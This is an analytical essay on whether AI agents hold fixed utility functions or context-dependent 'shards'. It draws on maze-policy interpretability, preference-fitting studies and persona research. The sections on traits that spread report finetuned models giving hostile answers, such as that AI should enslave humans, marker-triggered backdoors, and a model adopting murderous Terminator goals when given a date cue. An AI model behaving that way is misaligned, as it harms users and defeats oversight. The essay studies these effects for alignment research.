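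Mini, Grietzer and colleagues looked inside one of these agents in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), a project Turner supervised. Langosco and colleagues had trained fifteen versions of the maze network, each with the cheese confined to a different-sized region in the top right. Mini and colleagues mainly studied the version trained with the cheese always in the top-right 5 × 5 squares. It has 3.5 million parameters, sees the whole maze as an image, and chooses at each step whether to move up, down, left or right or stay put. It trained on 100,000 mazes for 200 million steps. Reaching the cheese gave a reward of 10 and ended the episode.

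When the cheese could be anywhere, the same network went to the cheese in some mazes and towards the top-right corner in others. To find out why, Mini and colleagues used mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner split at a "decision square", and excluded those with the cheese in the region where it was placed during training. In the remaining 5,239 mazes, the mouse reached the cheese 71.4 per cent of the time.

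Always predicting that the mouse would go for the cheese would be right 71.4 per cent of the time. A statistical model that used three distances was right 82.4 per cent of the time. The mouse was more likely to go for the cheese when each of these distances was short.

| Distance | Accuracy without it | Networks in which a greater distance made cheese less likely |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese to top-right corner, in a straight line | 75.9% | 13 of 13 |
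| Decision square to cheese, in steps | 81.9% | 13 of 13 |
| Decision square to cheese, in a straight line | 81.7% | 9 of 13 |

The right-hand column covers every version of the network except two. Those two had the smallest cheese regions in training and never pursued cheese outside the top-right area.

The straight-line distance to the cheese interested the researchers because it shouldn't matter to an efficient reward-seeker. Training makes later rewards count for less, so what should matter is the number of steps to the cheese, and the mouse can't walk through walls. If the mouse is more drawn to cheese that looks close, it is rather like a person tempted by sweets in plain view. But this effect was the least consistent of the three. It was absent or reversed in four of the thirteen networks, and leaving it out lowers accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points. Mini and colleagues were more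 cautious about it than about the effect of the number of steps.

### Editing the cheese channels

About halfway through the network, its activity forms 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of numbers. Mini and colleagues looked at these channels while moving the cheese and found eleven whose high values followed it.

To test what these eleven channels did, the researchers ran the network in one maze but replaced the channels' activity with activity recorded in another. If the channels carry only the cheese's location, the swap should have no effect when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. Across 200 mazes, such a swap changed the network's most likely move at the decision square 11 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent when the cheese was in different places. The channels therefore mostly carry the cheese's location, along with some other information.

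The researchers could also direct the mouse to a place with no cheese. They set a single number in channel 55 to a high value at the position corresponding to their target, and the mouse often went there. In 13 × 13 mazes without cheese, the average probability of each correct step towards the target was 0.647 with this edit and 0.695 when they edited all eleven channels. At 0.647 per step, the mouse would complete a ten-step path without a wrong move only about 1.3 per cent of the time, though it might still arrive after correcting itself. Targets far from the route to the top-right corner were harder to reach. Real cheese in the target square attracted the mouse more reliably than either edit, so the network must have other circuits that track cheese.

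Mini and colleagues also edited the network's activity using a "cheese vector". They made it by recording the activity at the start of a maze with cheese and subtracting the activity in the same maze without cheese. Subtracting this vector from later activity made the mouse much less likely to turn towards the cheese, but adding it had no effect. They made a similar "corner vector" by comparing a maze in which the mouse could reach the extreme top right with one in which it couldn't. Adding this vector drew the mouse towards the corner, but subtracting it didn't keep the mouse away. Adding the corner vector and subtracting the cheese vector at the same time produced both effects.

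A reader of *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, the post that first announced these results, asked why channel 55 should count as part of the mouse's motivation and not just its belief about where the cheese is. One of the researchers replied that "cheese-seeking motivation" is shorthand for whatever circuits attract the mouse to a place that normally contains cheese, and that changing where the mouse thinks the cheese is changes what those circuits do. This is a reasonable use of "motivation", but a mouse that wanted cheese equally in every maze would also need to know where it was, and the same edits would mislead it. Subtracting the cheese vector often had the same effect as hiding the cheese, which also suggests that the edit changed what the network detected. The editing results are good evidence that the network has components that track the cheese and affect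 its behaviour, but they don't show that how strongly it pursues cheese varies with context, which is the question that matters for shard theory.

### Two goals, or a habit of going up and right?

A fixed utility function can explain why the mouse prefers nearby cheese. Suppose the mouse values the cheese and the corner equally, at 1 each, and discounts both by 5 per cent per step. If the cheese is 4 steps away and the corner is 10, the cheese is worth 0.81 and the corner 0.60, so the mouse goes to the cheese. If we swap the distances, it goes to the corner.

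This explanation fits the rest of the data poorly. It implies that the distance from the decision square to the corner should matter as much as the distance to the cheese, but the distance to the corner on its own predicted the mouse's choice no better than always guessing "cheese". It also doesn't explain the strongest of the three effects, which was the distance between the cheese and the corner. Reaching the cheese ends the episode, so under this explanation that distance shouldn't matter.

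*Exploring shard-like behavior*, a 2024 follow-up on the same network, gives some evidence that the network isn't simply bad at recognising cheese in places where it never saw any during training. The study put the mouse and the cheese in every possible pair of positions in a maze without walls, and trained simple classifiers to tell from the network's activity whether there was any cheese. In most layers the classifiers were always right, even when the mouse was far from the cheese. But the cheese changed the mouse's moves only when the mouse was close. The later layers also responded much more strongly to nearby cheese, and their response had faded considerably when the mouse was about four squares away diagonally.

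In terms of the gated sum, the information about cheese is always present, and something later in the network determines how much influence it has. This is the best evidence from this network that activation strength depends on context. But a classifier can use information that the network itself ignores, and the follow-up describes its results as correlations. The network was also never trained on mazes without walls.

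The evidence for a corner-shard is much weaker, because nobody has identified the circuits that would make it up. In the mazes without walls or cheese, the mouse headed for the upper right only when near an edge or a corner, and had no clear direction in the middle. In ordinary mazes, it often stopped short of the corner. The original post says the agent's goals are richer than "get the cheese" and "go to the top right", and that the researchers had at first dismissed the cases that didn't fit.

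Most of the observations fit the rule "keep going up and to the right unless there is cheese nearby." This is simpler than giving the mouse two goals, and it doesn't require the mouse to value the corner as an outcome, but the influence of cheese still depends on context. Shard theory allows shards made of reflexes, so the rule counts against the idea that the mouse weighs two prizes, but not against shards. The rule also means we can't represent the mouse by assigning utilities to the cheese and the corner and adding them.

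### Goals in the weights of a larger agent

*Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* (2025) looked for goals in an agent with much more to do. The agent is a network of about 5 million parameters that plays Craftax, a two-dimensional game resembling Minecraft. It earns rewards for a long list of achievements, many of which depend on others. For example, it needs wood to make a crafting table, and a crafting table to make a pickaxe.

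The author first tried to read the agent's current goal from its internal activity. Simple classifiers given this activity could predict which item the agent would gather next, or which achievement it would complete, but classifiers given only the state of the game did just as well. Editing the activity using the classifiers' results didn't redirect the agent. The author concluded that the agent doesn't explicitly represent its goals. That is plausible, but the classifiers' equal accuracy is weak evidence for it. If the state of the game already makes the next goal obvious, internal activity can't improve the prediction, even if the agent does represent its goal.

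Editing the weights worked better. The author trained a copy of the agent further with a single reward, such as for killing cows, then copied only the weights that had changed most into the original agent. Copying between 500 and 50,000 of the 5 million weights made the original as good at the new goal as the retrained copy. Repeating the training for the same goal changed many of the same weights, and the weights for hunting zombies overlapped a good deal with those for hunting skeletons. When the author transferred the weights for two goals at once, the agent usually pursued both.

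The author suggests that the extra training strengthened shards the agent already had, such as reflexes that make it mine coal when coal is nearby. The results fit this well, but they would also fit if the training had built a new cow-hunting habit in a small part of the network. To test whether the original agent had a cow-shard, one could weaken the same weights in that agent and see whether it stopped hunting cows but still gathered wood and fought zombies. It would also help to know whether those weights matter when no cows are around.

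Other trained agents do seem to plan. In work from 2024 and 2025, Taufeeque et al. and Bush et al. found that a network trained on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban had learned to plan by searching both forwards from the present position and backwards from the goal. The Craftax agent's reliance on reflexes may therefore be specific to its task and training, and it is risky to assume that larger agents work the same way.

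### Traits that spread

Language models learn a great deal from text before reinforcement learning begins, and further training can change them in unexpectedly broad ways. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes code with security flaws and doesn't tell the user. Afterwards, the model gave harmful or hostile answers to selected questions unrelated to code about 20 per cent of the time, sometimes saying that AI should enslave humans. When the users in the training examples instead asked for insecure code for a security class, the model learned to write the code without becoming hostile.

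In another version, Betley and colleagues trained the model to write insecure code only when the prompt contained a marker. Its hostile answers to other questions then also depended on the marker. This is a clear case of a broad trait that is active in one context and hidden in others, although the researchers had put the marker in the training data.

Several groups then found internal directions that control such traits. For *Persona Vectors*, Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) had open models answer the same questions under opposite instructions, such as to be evil or to be helpful, and subtracted the average activity under one instruction from the average under the other. The cheese vector was made in much the same way. Adding the resulting vector to a model's activity made the model act evil, and the method also worked for flattery and for making things up. When further training strengthened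 one of these traits, the model's activity had usually shifted along the corresponding vector.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, identified a feature in GPT-4o that became more active after training on bad advice or insecure code. In ordinary text, it responds most strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening the feature made the model's answers more harmful, and weakening it in the misaligned models made their answers less harmful. Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, found that they could use a direction from one misaligned model to remove most of the misalignment from others trained on different data.

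### Separate shards or whole characters

These results have two natural explanations. One is that a language model has many separate shards, and training on insecure code strengthens computations for deceiving or harming the user, which are also active in other conversations. The other is that the model has learned from text to imitate many characters, and training changes which one it plays. Someone who secretly plants security flaws probably has other unpleasant traits, so the model takes those on as well.

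If a model chooses between characters, training examples act as evidence about who is speaking. Suppose a hostile programmer would write a particular flawed answer with probability 0.5, and a helpful assistant with probability 0.01. Each example of that answer multiplies the odds in favour of the hostile programmer by 50. In Critch's result, the weights of two parties with different beliefs shift by the same formula. Real training doesn't do exactly this calculation, but the calculation helps explain the security-class examples. A helpful assistant would also write flawed code if a teacher asked for it, so those examples barely change the odds.

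A later experiment by Betley and others favours this explanation. *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025) describes a model trained on benevolent goals that match those of the protective Terminator in *Terminator 2*. When told that the year was 1984, when the first film is set, the model adopted the murderous goals of that film's Terminator, which it hadn't been trained to pursue in any year. Past rewards for particular actions in particular contexts can't explain this, but a model that identifies the character from the date could easily behave this way.

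In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) compared models' internal activity as the models played hundreds of characters. The activity varied mainly with how closely the character resembled the models' usual helpful assistant. Shifting the activity along this one direction, away from the assistant, made the models more likely to say they were someone else. Some conversations caused a similar shift without any intervention, particularly when users were emotionally vulnerable or asked the model to reflect on its own nature. Context can therefore change many traits together. But a set of shards that often activate together would look much like a character, so finding a single direction that controls many traits doesn't show whether the model has shards or characters.

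Researchers could separate the two explanations by training two small language models from scratch on invented stories. In the first model's stories, dog lovers tend to lie and diamond lovers tend to be honest. In the second model's stories, this is reversed. The researchers would then reward both models for choosing dogs over diamonds, in tasks where honesty never comes up, and test whether they lie more than before. If reward strengthens a separate dog-shard, both models should be about as honest as before. If it selects a character, the first model should lie more and the second should not. If the researchers rewarded this choice only in park scenes, they could also test whether any change in honesty is limited to those scenes.

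A shard theorist could reply that the stories had connected the circuits for dogs with those for lying, so strengthening one strengthened the other. To test this, the researchers could find the internal direction that distinguishes lying characters from honest ones and suppress it in the first model. If the model stopped lying but still chose dogs, its preference for dogs would not depend on playing a liar. If it chose as it had before the reward, the training would have changed which character it played.

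## Do the choices of language models fit one utility function?

Shards and characters are both explanations of a model's choices. Researchers can also study the choices directly by asking a language model which outcome it prefers in each of thousands of pairs. If a single utility function u(o) predicts the answers, the model at least answers like an agent with fixed values. Several groups have fitted such functions with high accuracy. Others have found that the answers depend on the wording of the question, the options offered and the task in which the question comes up.

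### Turning choices into utilities

A model may answer the same question differently from one attempt to the next, so the data are frequencies. The Thurstonian model is one way to turn them into utilities. It assumes that the utility of an outcome o fluctuates around an average μ(o) with variance σ²(o), following a normal distribution, and that the agent picks whichever option is higher at that moment. The probability of choosing x over y is then

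P(x over y) = Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)] )

Here Φ is the standard normal distribution function, which maps 0 to 50 per cent, 0.7 to 76 per cent and 1.4 to 92 per cent. Fitting the model means finding the averages and variances that bring these probabilities closest to the observed frequencies.

Suppose a language model chooses between a dog, a diamond and juice, with one of these patterns:

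| Pattern | Dog over diamond | Diamond over juice | Dog over juice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fits | 76% | 76% | 92% |
| Right order, wrong strengths | 76% | 76% | 60% |
| Cycle | 76% | 76% | 24% |

Averages of 1.4, 0.7 and 0, with a variance of one half for each outcome, reproduce the first row exactly. No utility function can reproduce the cycle, because its preferences aren't transitive, so at least one of the three pairs will always be wrong. The middle row has no cycle, but it doesn't fit either. If the dog beats the diamond 76 per cent of the time and the diamond beats juice equally often, the dog must beat juice at least 76 per cent of the time, whatever the variances. Researchers often measure fit by checking only which option the model picked more often, and the middle row fits perfectly by that measure.

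### Utility Engineering

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, applied this method to 23 language models, 18 open and 5 proprietary. They wrote 500 outcomes, ranging from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid hitting the Earth. Each prompt described two outcomes and told the model to answer only "A" or "B". They usually gave the model each prompt ten times, and also swapped the order of the options. Since 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, they used an algorithm to choose which pairs to ask about, favoring pairs with similar fitted utilities and outcomes that had appeared in few comparisons. With only 144 scenarios, *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) applied the same method to all 10,296 pairs.

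Mazeika and colleagues found that a utility function fitted larger models better, predicting more of the choices held out of the fit. Cycles also became rarer, making up less than 1 per cent of randomly chosen triples in the largest models, compared with the 25 per cent that would be expected from a model answering at random. Larger models also came closer to valuing a lottery at the average utility of its outcomes. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

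The researchers concluded that coherent value systems emerge as models grow. Some of the values were disturbing. To compare how GPT-4o valued the lives of people in different countries, they fitted a curve for N lives in country X:

U_X(N) = a_X · ln N + b_X

On this basis, GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

An exchange rate like this can come from a fairly weak preference. If a is the same for both countries, the exchange rate is exp[(b_Japan − b_US) / a]. Suppose a is 0.2 and the two variances add up to 1. A model that chose one Japanese life over one American life 68 per cent of the time would then have an exchange rate of ten to one. If a were 1, the same preference would give a rate of about 1.6 to one. A large exchange rate may therefore mean that the model's choices depend little on the number of lives, rather than that they strongly favour one country.

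Another of their results fits badly with a single utility function over dated outcomes. When GPT-4o chose between $1,000 now and other sums paid up to 60 months later, its choices followed a hyperbolic curve, like those of the person whose ranking of $500 and $505 reversed as the dates approached.

### Option order and forced choice

When GPT-4o had no clear preference between two outcomes, it often answered "A" whichever outcome came first, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way of expressing indifference when the prompt doesn't allow it. They average the answers over both orders, which turns "always A" into a 50–50 split, and find that utilities then predict the remaining choices considerably better.

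That is a reasonable way to handle the order effect, but a model might also always answer "A" because it doesn't rank the outcomes at all. If the choice is between a dog and a diamond, adding $10 to the dog would distinguish this from indifference, because the $10 should settle the choice only for an indifferent model. The forced choice hides this difference, so a model's decisiveness, which Mazeika and colleagues use as a sign of completeness, is weak evidence that its preferences are complete in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense.

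In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested what happens when a model can decline to choose. They asked GPT-4o to compare the value of lives in 11 countries, once on a four-point scale with no neutral option and once on a five-point scale with one. GPT-4o favoured some countries on the four-point scale but chose "no preference" for every pair on the five-point scale.

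The same study compared five leading models on 180 survey questions, changing only the order of the answers or whether the model replied with a number or in words. These changes often moved the answers by more than the typical difference between people in different countries. The models also rated pairs of job application letters written in contrasting cultural styles, such as one stressing the long term and one stressing the short term. For that contrast, asking for reasons before the rating had an effect size of 0.77, compared with 0.05 for rating the letters separately instead of side by side. Telling the model to answer as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach also changed some of the ratings.

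Khan and colleagues conclude that the answers are largely constructed in response to how the question is asked, as economists say people's preferences can be. But GPT-4o's forced choices consistently favoured particular countries, which random choices wouldn't do. Someone with a slight bias might choose "no preference" when it was available and reveal the bias when it wasn't. The neutral answer also doesn't show which lives GPT-4o would save if it had to act. The experiment does show that a utility function fitted to forced choices can't predict what the model says when it has a third option.

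Mazeika and colleagues had made similar checks and found much more stability. They translated the questions into six other languages, introduced typing errors, rephrased the request and replaced "A" and "B" with other labels. They also put the questions at the end of long records of software work. In GPT-4o and its smaller version, the fitted utilities stayed highly correlated across these changes. But the software records were unrelated to the choices, so this check didn't test whether a model would choose differently if the choice were part of its work.

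### The same choice in different tasks

*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) studied choices that models made as part of a task. Five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two versions of Llama, chose between the same pairs of options while answering a plain question or writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. Each model could reason for up to 768 tokens (word fragments) before choosing. The experiments produced more than 1.2 million decisions.

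In the first experiment, the models compared 15 countries on six traits, such as "vibes" and life expectancy. For each model and trait, the researchers compared the country rankings between every pair of contexts, making 300 comparisons in all. The rankings differed significantly in 111 of these, or 37 per cent, when chance would produce about 15. Relative to its own average, each of the five models leaned towards richer countries when answering the plain question and towards poorer ones in the video script. Asking a plain question therefore doesn't measure a model's average preference over many tasks.

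The second experiment fitted utilities to 50 outcomes. The broad order of the categories of outcome stayed the same when the task changed, but rankings within a category varied substantially. The exchange rate between two outcomes, such as lives in one region and lives in another, changed by a median factor of 2.47. Rephrasing the prompt or changing the randomness setting had much less effect than changing the task.

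When a new context shifts a model's exchange rate by a factor of 2.47, its choices could change a little or a lot, depending on the value of a in the logarithmic curve. Suppose the model was equally likely to choose either of two options before the shift. It would now choose the favoured option 57 per cent of the time if a is 0.2, and 82 per cent of the time if a is 1.

It is also unclear whose preferences the experiment measured, because in the video script the model speaks as the user. The script and the school essay also have different audiences, and a writer with constant values may recommend different countries to a teacher and to people online. Different recommendations count against a fixed u(o) only if recommending a given country has the same consequences in each task, and a sentence in an essay doesn't have the same consequences as a sentence in a video.

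Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest number of significant differences between contexts (33 of 60), and the smallest model, Llama-3.1-8B, had the fewest (15 of 60). Trhlik and colleagues suggest that sensitivity to context grows with capability, but five models from several developers are weak evidence for this. A more capable model may also answer more consistently within each context, which would make a shift of the same size easier to detect.

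Changing the character that a model plays has a larger effect. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) fitted utilities to models' choices between tasks and trained a simple classifier to predict those utilities from the models' internal activity. The predicted utilities were lower for harmful tasks than for benign ones when the model played its usual assistant, but higher when it played an evil character. Although the classifier was trained only on the assistant, it could also predict the utilities of other characters. The model may therefore use much the same internal process to evaluate options in each role, with different results.

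### From answers to actions

A model that says it prefers one outcome may do nothing to bring it about. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, first repeated the fitting procedure with seven newer models and four kinds of outcome: political policies, and lives saved among people of different religions, people of different nationalities, and animals of different species. The utilities predicted an average of 94.4 per cent of the choices left out of the fit, and at least 88.9 per cent for every pairing of model and kind of outcome.

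They then offered the models incentives. They told each model that its essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations were for a competition, and that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its work won. The model wrote two versions of each piece, one for an outcome from the top third of its own ranking and one for an outcome from the bottom third. Other language models judged the two versions without knowing about the promises.

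| Comparison | How often the first version won |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome, against a dispreferred one | 51.2% |
| Instruction to make a strong effort, against no such instruction | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class essayist", against "a skilled essayist" (or translator, etc.) | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome, against no promised outcome | 40.5% |

The first result is no better than chance, even with 8,400 pairs. The models were capable of better work, since their work improved when they were told to try harder. They may not have believed in the sponsor, but promising a harmful outcome did make their work worse. That decline might be a reaction to harmful text rather than an attempt to prevent the outcome, so it doesn't settle whether the models took the promises seriously.

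In shard terms, a computation that favours one nationality might be active when the model compares lives and nearly inactive when it writes an essay. A simpler explanation is that the model answers questions about lives consistently but has no goal corresponding to its answers. Both explanations predict that the model's choices between outcomes will fit a utility function, but that the quality of an essay won't depend on the outcome offered for writing it.

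Models' preferences sometimes carry over between contexts. Zhou and Ackerman cite a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences matched the advice they gave about donations and the requests they refused, though the preferences had mixed or no effects on how well the models performed tasks. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) had 20 models from ten companies choose between tasks that they then had to perform. All of them had similar preferences over questions and occupational tasks. This agreement makes it less likely that each model's choices were arbitrary, but the models could all still change their preferences with context.

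Researchers can also test a model's preferences by varying quantities. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) arranges outcomes in "ladders" of increasing size and compares each step with the same outside alternative 20 times. If a model prefers more dogs to fewer, it should choose two dogs over a diamond at least as often as it chooses one dog over the diamond, allowing for chance. A model could rank two dogs above one and still fail this test, in which case its ranking of dogs would be consistent but wouldn't tell us how it trades dogs for anything else.

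### Values in ordinary conversations

*Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) studied the values that Anthropic's model Claude expressed in conversations with ordinary users, most of which don't require a choice between unrelated things. The researchers took 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025, about nine in ten of which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and kept the 308,210 in which the answers depended substantially on interpretation. They then had Claude itself identify the values in each conversation, defined as any consideration about what is good or desirable that appeared to influence a response. Human reviewers agreed with the results in 98.8 per cent of the cases they checked.

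The method found 3,307 different values. The most common were helpfulness (23.4 per cent of the conversations), professionalism (22.9 per cent) and transparency (17.4 per cent). Transparency, helpfulness and thoroughness varied least from task to task. Most of the others were rare and tied to particular topics. Claude disproportionately expressed "healthy boundaries" when giving relationship advice, "historical accuracy" when discussing controversial events, and "human agency" when discussing the ethics of technology.

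The values Claude expressed also depended on the user's values. When Claude supported a user's values, it expressed the same value in 20.1 per cent of cases, compared with 1.2 per cent when it strongly resisted them. Strong resistance occurred in 3 per cent of conversations, often when users wanted help with something harmful. In these conversations, Claude stated its values more openly, particularly its values about ethics and knowledge.

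A stable utility function could produce all these patterns. Suppose a model always gives historical accuracy and healthy boundaries the same weight. It will still mention accuracy when asked about a war and boundaries when asked about an intrusive parent, because those are the considerations that matter to each question. The counts record which considerations come up in a conversation, but testing whether their weights change would require conversations on several topics in which accuracy and boundaries conflict, with the same amount of each at stake every time. Huang and colleagues also warn that no one can fully determine a model's underlying values from conversations, and that Claude may be biased in judging itself.

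Conflicts between principles are more informative, because the model has to give one of them up. For example, a model might endorse both honesty and kindness, then have to tell a friend whether a bad poem is good. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) compares the principles that models endorse in general terms with their choices in detailed scenarios. *Mind the Gap* (2026) examines how the method of asking affects the gap between the two. Such a gap could exist even if the model had a fixed utility function, because the model may weigh honesty and kindness the same way in every scenario but describe the weights badly when asked about them in the abstract. If it gave up honesty to spare a poet's feelings but not a cook's, when the work was equally bad and the feelings equally hurt, that would be better evidence that the weights changed.

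### Systematic and random mistakes

Models also behave inconsistently when they repeat the same task. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models fail by making the same mistake every time or by making different mistakes. They divided the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the model's typical answer is from the correct one, and variance measures how much its answers differ from one attempt to another. "Error-incoherence" is the variance divided by the total error, so it is 0 if the model always fails in the same way and approaches 1 if its failures are entirely inconsistent.

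Take ten tasks that a model can pass or fail, and suppose that it passes half of its attempts overall. If it always fails the same five tasks, its error-incoherence is 0. If it passes each of the ten tasks half the time, its error-incoherence is 0.5. On a single task of this kind, the measure simply equals the success rate. (This is the squared-error version, which the researchers used for coding. For multiple-choice questions, they mainly used a version based on the probabilities that the model gives to each answer.)

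The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models on science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. They usually took at least 30 samples per question. Error-incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. Because longer reasoning often means a harder question, they also compared short and long attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were more incoherent, though about equally accurate.

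As the Qwen3 models grew to 32 billion parameters, they made fewer mistakes on questions of every difficulty. The remaining mistakes became more systematic on easy questions and more random on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate an optimiser taking steps towards the minimum of a mathematical function. The larger networks reduced bias faster than variance, so they learned which target to aim for sooner than they learned to reach it reliably. Averaging several attempts reduced the variance, as expected, but an agent that acts in the world often can't undo an action and try again.

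Hägele and colleagues infer that future AI failures may resemble industrial accidents more than the determined pursuit of a wrong goal. That is plausible for tasks with a correct answer, and they limit their claims to match. They say the targets they used had little wrong with them, and they expect bias to dominate if developers train a capable model on a badly chosen target. They also measured distance from their own target, not from any goal the model might have. An agent that is told to fetch a dog but wants a diamond, and searches for the diamond carelessly, will fail at its assigned task in varied ways.

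The measure is also a poor test of whether values depend on context. An agent that always takes the dog at the kennel and the diamond at the jeweller's does the same thing on every visit to either place. If researchers repeat one visit many times, they find no variance at all. Compare it with an agent that has one fixed exchange rate but carries out its plans carelessly:

| | Utilities fitted in one context | Exchange rate in different contexts | Repeated attempts at one task |
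|---|---|---|---|
| Values depend on context, precise actions | Fit perfectly | Changes | Same result every time |
| Fixed values, careless actions | Fit with some noise | Constant | Results vary |

In their multiple-choice tests, the researchers did vary one part of the context: they gave the model different worked examples each time and counted any effect of those examples as variance. Even a reliable effect of context can therefore look like randomness if researchers don't record which context produced which answer.

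### How a good fit can hide changing values

A utility function can predict most of a model's choices in two contexts even if some of the model's preferences reverse between them. Suppose there are 100 outcomes, in ten groups of ten. The model always chooses an outcome from a higher group over one from a lower group, but its preferences within each group completely reverse between the park and the office. Of the 4,950 possible pairs of outcomes, 450 are within a group. A utility function fitted in the park therefore correctly predicts the other 4,500 choices in the office, or 91 per cent, but gets all 450 choices within groups wrong.

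Trhlik and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern, in which the order of the broad categories stayed stable but the rankings within them changed. The pattern also explains how the high accuracy that Mazeika and colleagues reported is compatible with large changes in exchange rates. Most models will prefer a cure for a disease to an asteroid impact in any context. Such pairs raise the accuracy of a fitted utility function, but they don't test the trade-offs where a fixed function and a set of shards would lead to different choices.

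If researchers pool answers from different contexts, changes in preference between those contexts can look like noise. Suppose a language model chooses a dog over a diamond 90 per cent of the time in the park and 10 per cent of the time in the office. With equal numbers of questions from each place, it chooses the dog 50 per cent of the time overall, so the Thurstonian model treats the dog and the diamond as equally good, which is correct on average but wrong for both places.

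A model can also become more coherent and more sensitive to context at the same time. As it becomes more capable, it may rank options more consistently within each task and distinguish more finely between tasks. Its preferences would then form fewer cycles within any one task but differ more visibly across tasks. The model could also attempt longer tasks and fail at them in less predictable ways.

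### A test that would decide

To tell fixed values from context-dependent ones, researchers would have to measure the same trade-off in many contexts. For example, they could tell a model that they will really provide whichever it chooses, homes for stray dogs or diamonds for a museum. They would vary the number of homes and diamonds until the model is equally likely to choose either, which gives its exchange rate between them. Then they would repeat the measurement while the model is writing code, advising a user or editing a news report. The choice must not affect that work, so that its consequences are the same in every context.

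Researchers should give the model all the relevant information from the start, including how the dogs would live and what the museum would do with the diamonds. Otherwise a new context might change the model's beliefs, as the frog legs did for the diner. They should present both orders of the options equally often, and let the model decline to choose in some versions. They should also repeat each choice in each context, to compare variation within a context with variation between contexts.

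The same trade-off should then appear in what the model does. For example, the researchers could give it 20 steps to divide between filling in adoption forms for dogs and searching for diamonds within the museum's budget, without asking which it prefers. They would make the two jobs equally difficult, or measure how productive the model is at each and correct for the difference. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) notes that choices and numerical scores don't automatically share a scale. Answers and effort don't either, but stating each test's result in diamonds per dog would make the results comparable.

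If the exchange rate was the same in every context, in both answers and actions, a single u(o) would best describe how the model values dogs and diamonds. If the rates in answers and actions shifted together from one context to another, the model's values would depend on context. If only the answers shifted, the questions would have measured how the model talks in different settings. The model might also divide its steps regardless of how many dogs or diamonds they produced, as the writers in Zhou and Ackerman's competition ignored their prizes. Then neither a utility function nor a set of shards for dogs and diamonds would explain its work.

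Researchers would need roughly 800 choices in each context to reliably tell a 57 per cent chance of choosing the dog from a 50 per cent chance. That takes little computation for one-word answers but a lot for 20-step tasks, so a first experiment might use a few contexts that had already produced large shifts in answers. The researchers could fit one model with a constant exchange rate and another in which the rate depends on features of the context, such as the topic and the audience, then compare how well the two predict choices in contexts not used to fit them.

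## What does the way values are combined mean for aligning an AI system?

If an AI has many context-dependent values, its developers could get some of them right and others wrong. Udell finds this encouraging. He expects training to produce some shards for things people care about, along with many unrelated to them. As the shards become more intelligent, the human-compatible ones would bargain on our behalf and secure part of the outcome. An advanced AI might control resources far beyond the Earth, so even a small part could be worth a lot.

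Turner gave another reason for hope in November 2022. He argued that human-compatible shards don't have to give the right answer in every extreme case, because they guide the agent's planning and don't just grade the finished plans.

Both arguments hold only if a value with some influence on an agent's decisions keeps some influence on the outcome. Whether it does depends partly on how the agent combines its values.

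### What a small weight is worth

Suppose two values divide one unit of resources. The first has a weight of 0.9 and is of no interest to people. The second is human-compatible and has a weight of 0.1. Let s be the second value's share, and suppose that each value's utility equals its share. The weighted sum is then

0.9(1 − s) + 0.1s = 0.9 − 0.8s

This is highest when s is 0, so the human-compatible value gets nothing, as does the shard with the smaller weight in Ngo's example of the ten free hours.

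An agent could instead maximise the weighted product,

(1 − s)^0.9 · s^0.1

which is zero if either value gets nothing. Its logarithm is 0.9 ln(1 − s) + 0.1 ln s, which is highest when 0.1/s = 0.9/(1 − s). The human-compatible value therefore gets a share of 0.1, equal to its weight. This rule is a form of Nash bargaining, which Garrabrant (2022), in *Geometric Rationality*, groups with other techniques that tend to maximise a geometric average.

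The logarithm of the product is also the weighted sum for two values whose utilities are the logarithms of their shares. With sufficiently diminishing returns, then, the weighted sum gives the same split as the product:

| Utility of a share x | Human-compatible share, weighted sum | Human-compatible share, weighted product |
|---|---|---|
| x | 0% | 10% |
| √x | 1.2% | 10% |
| ln x | 10% | (not defined, since ln x is negative) |

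Udell expects the human-compatible shards to make up a small fraction of the agent's combined utility function, and infers that people would get a small fraction of what the agent controls. The inference holds in the bottom row but fails in the top one. If the agent's overall preferences meet the premises of Harsanyi's theorem, it maximises a weighted sum of the shards' utilities, and an AI that wants as many diamonds as possible may value each additional diamond as much as the last.

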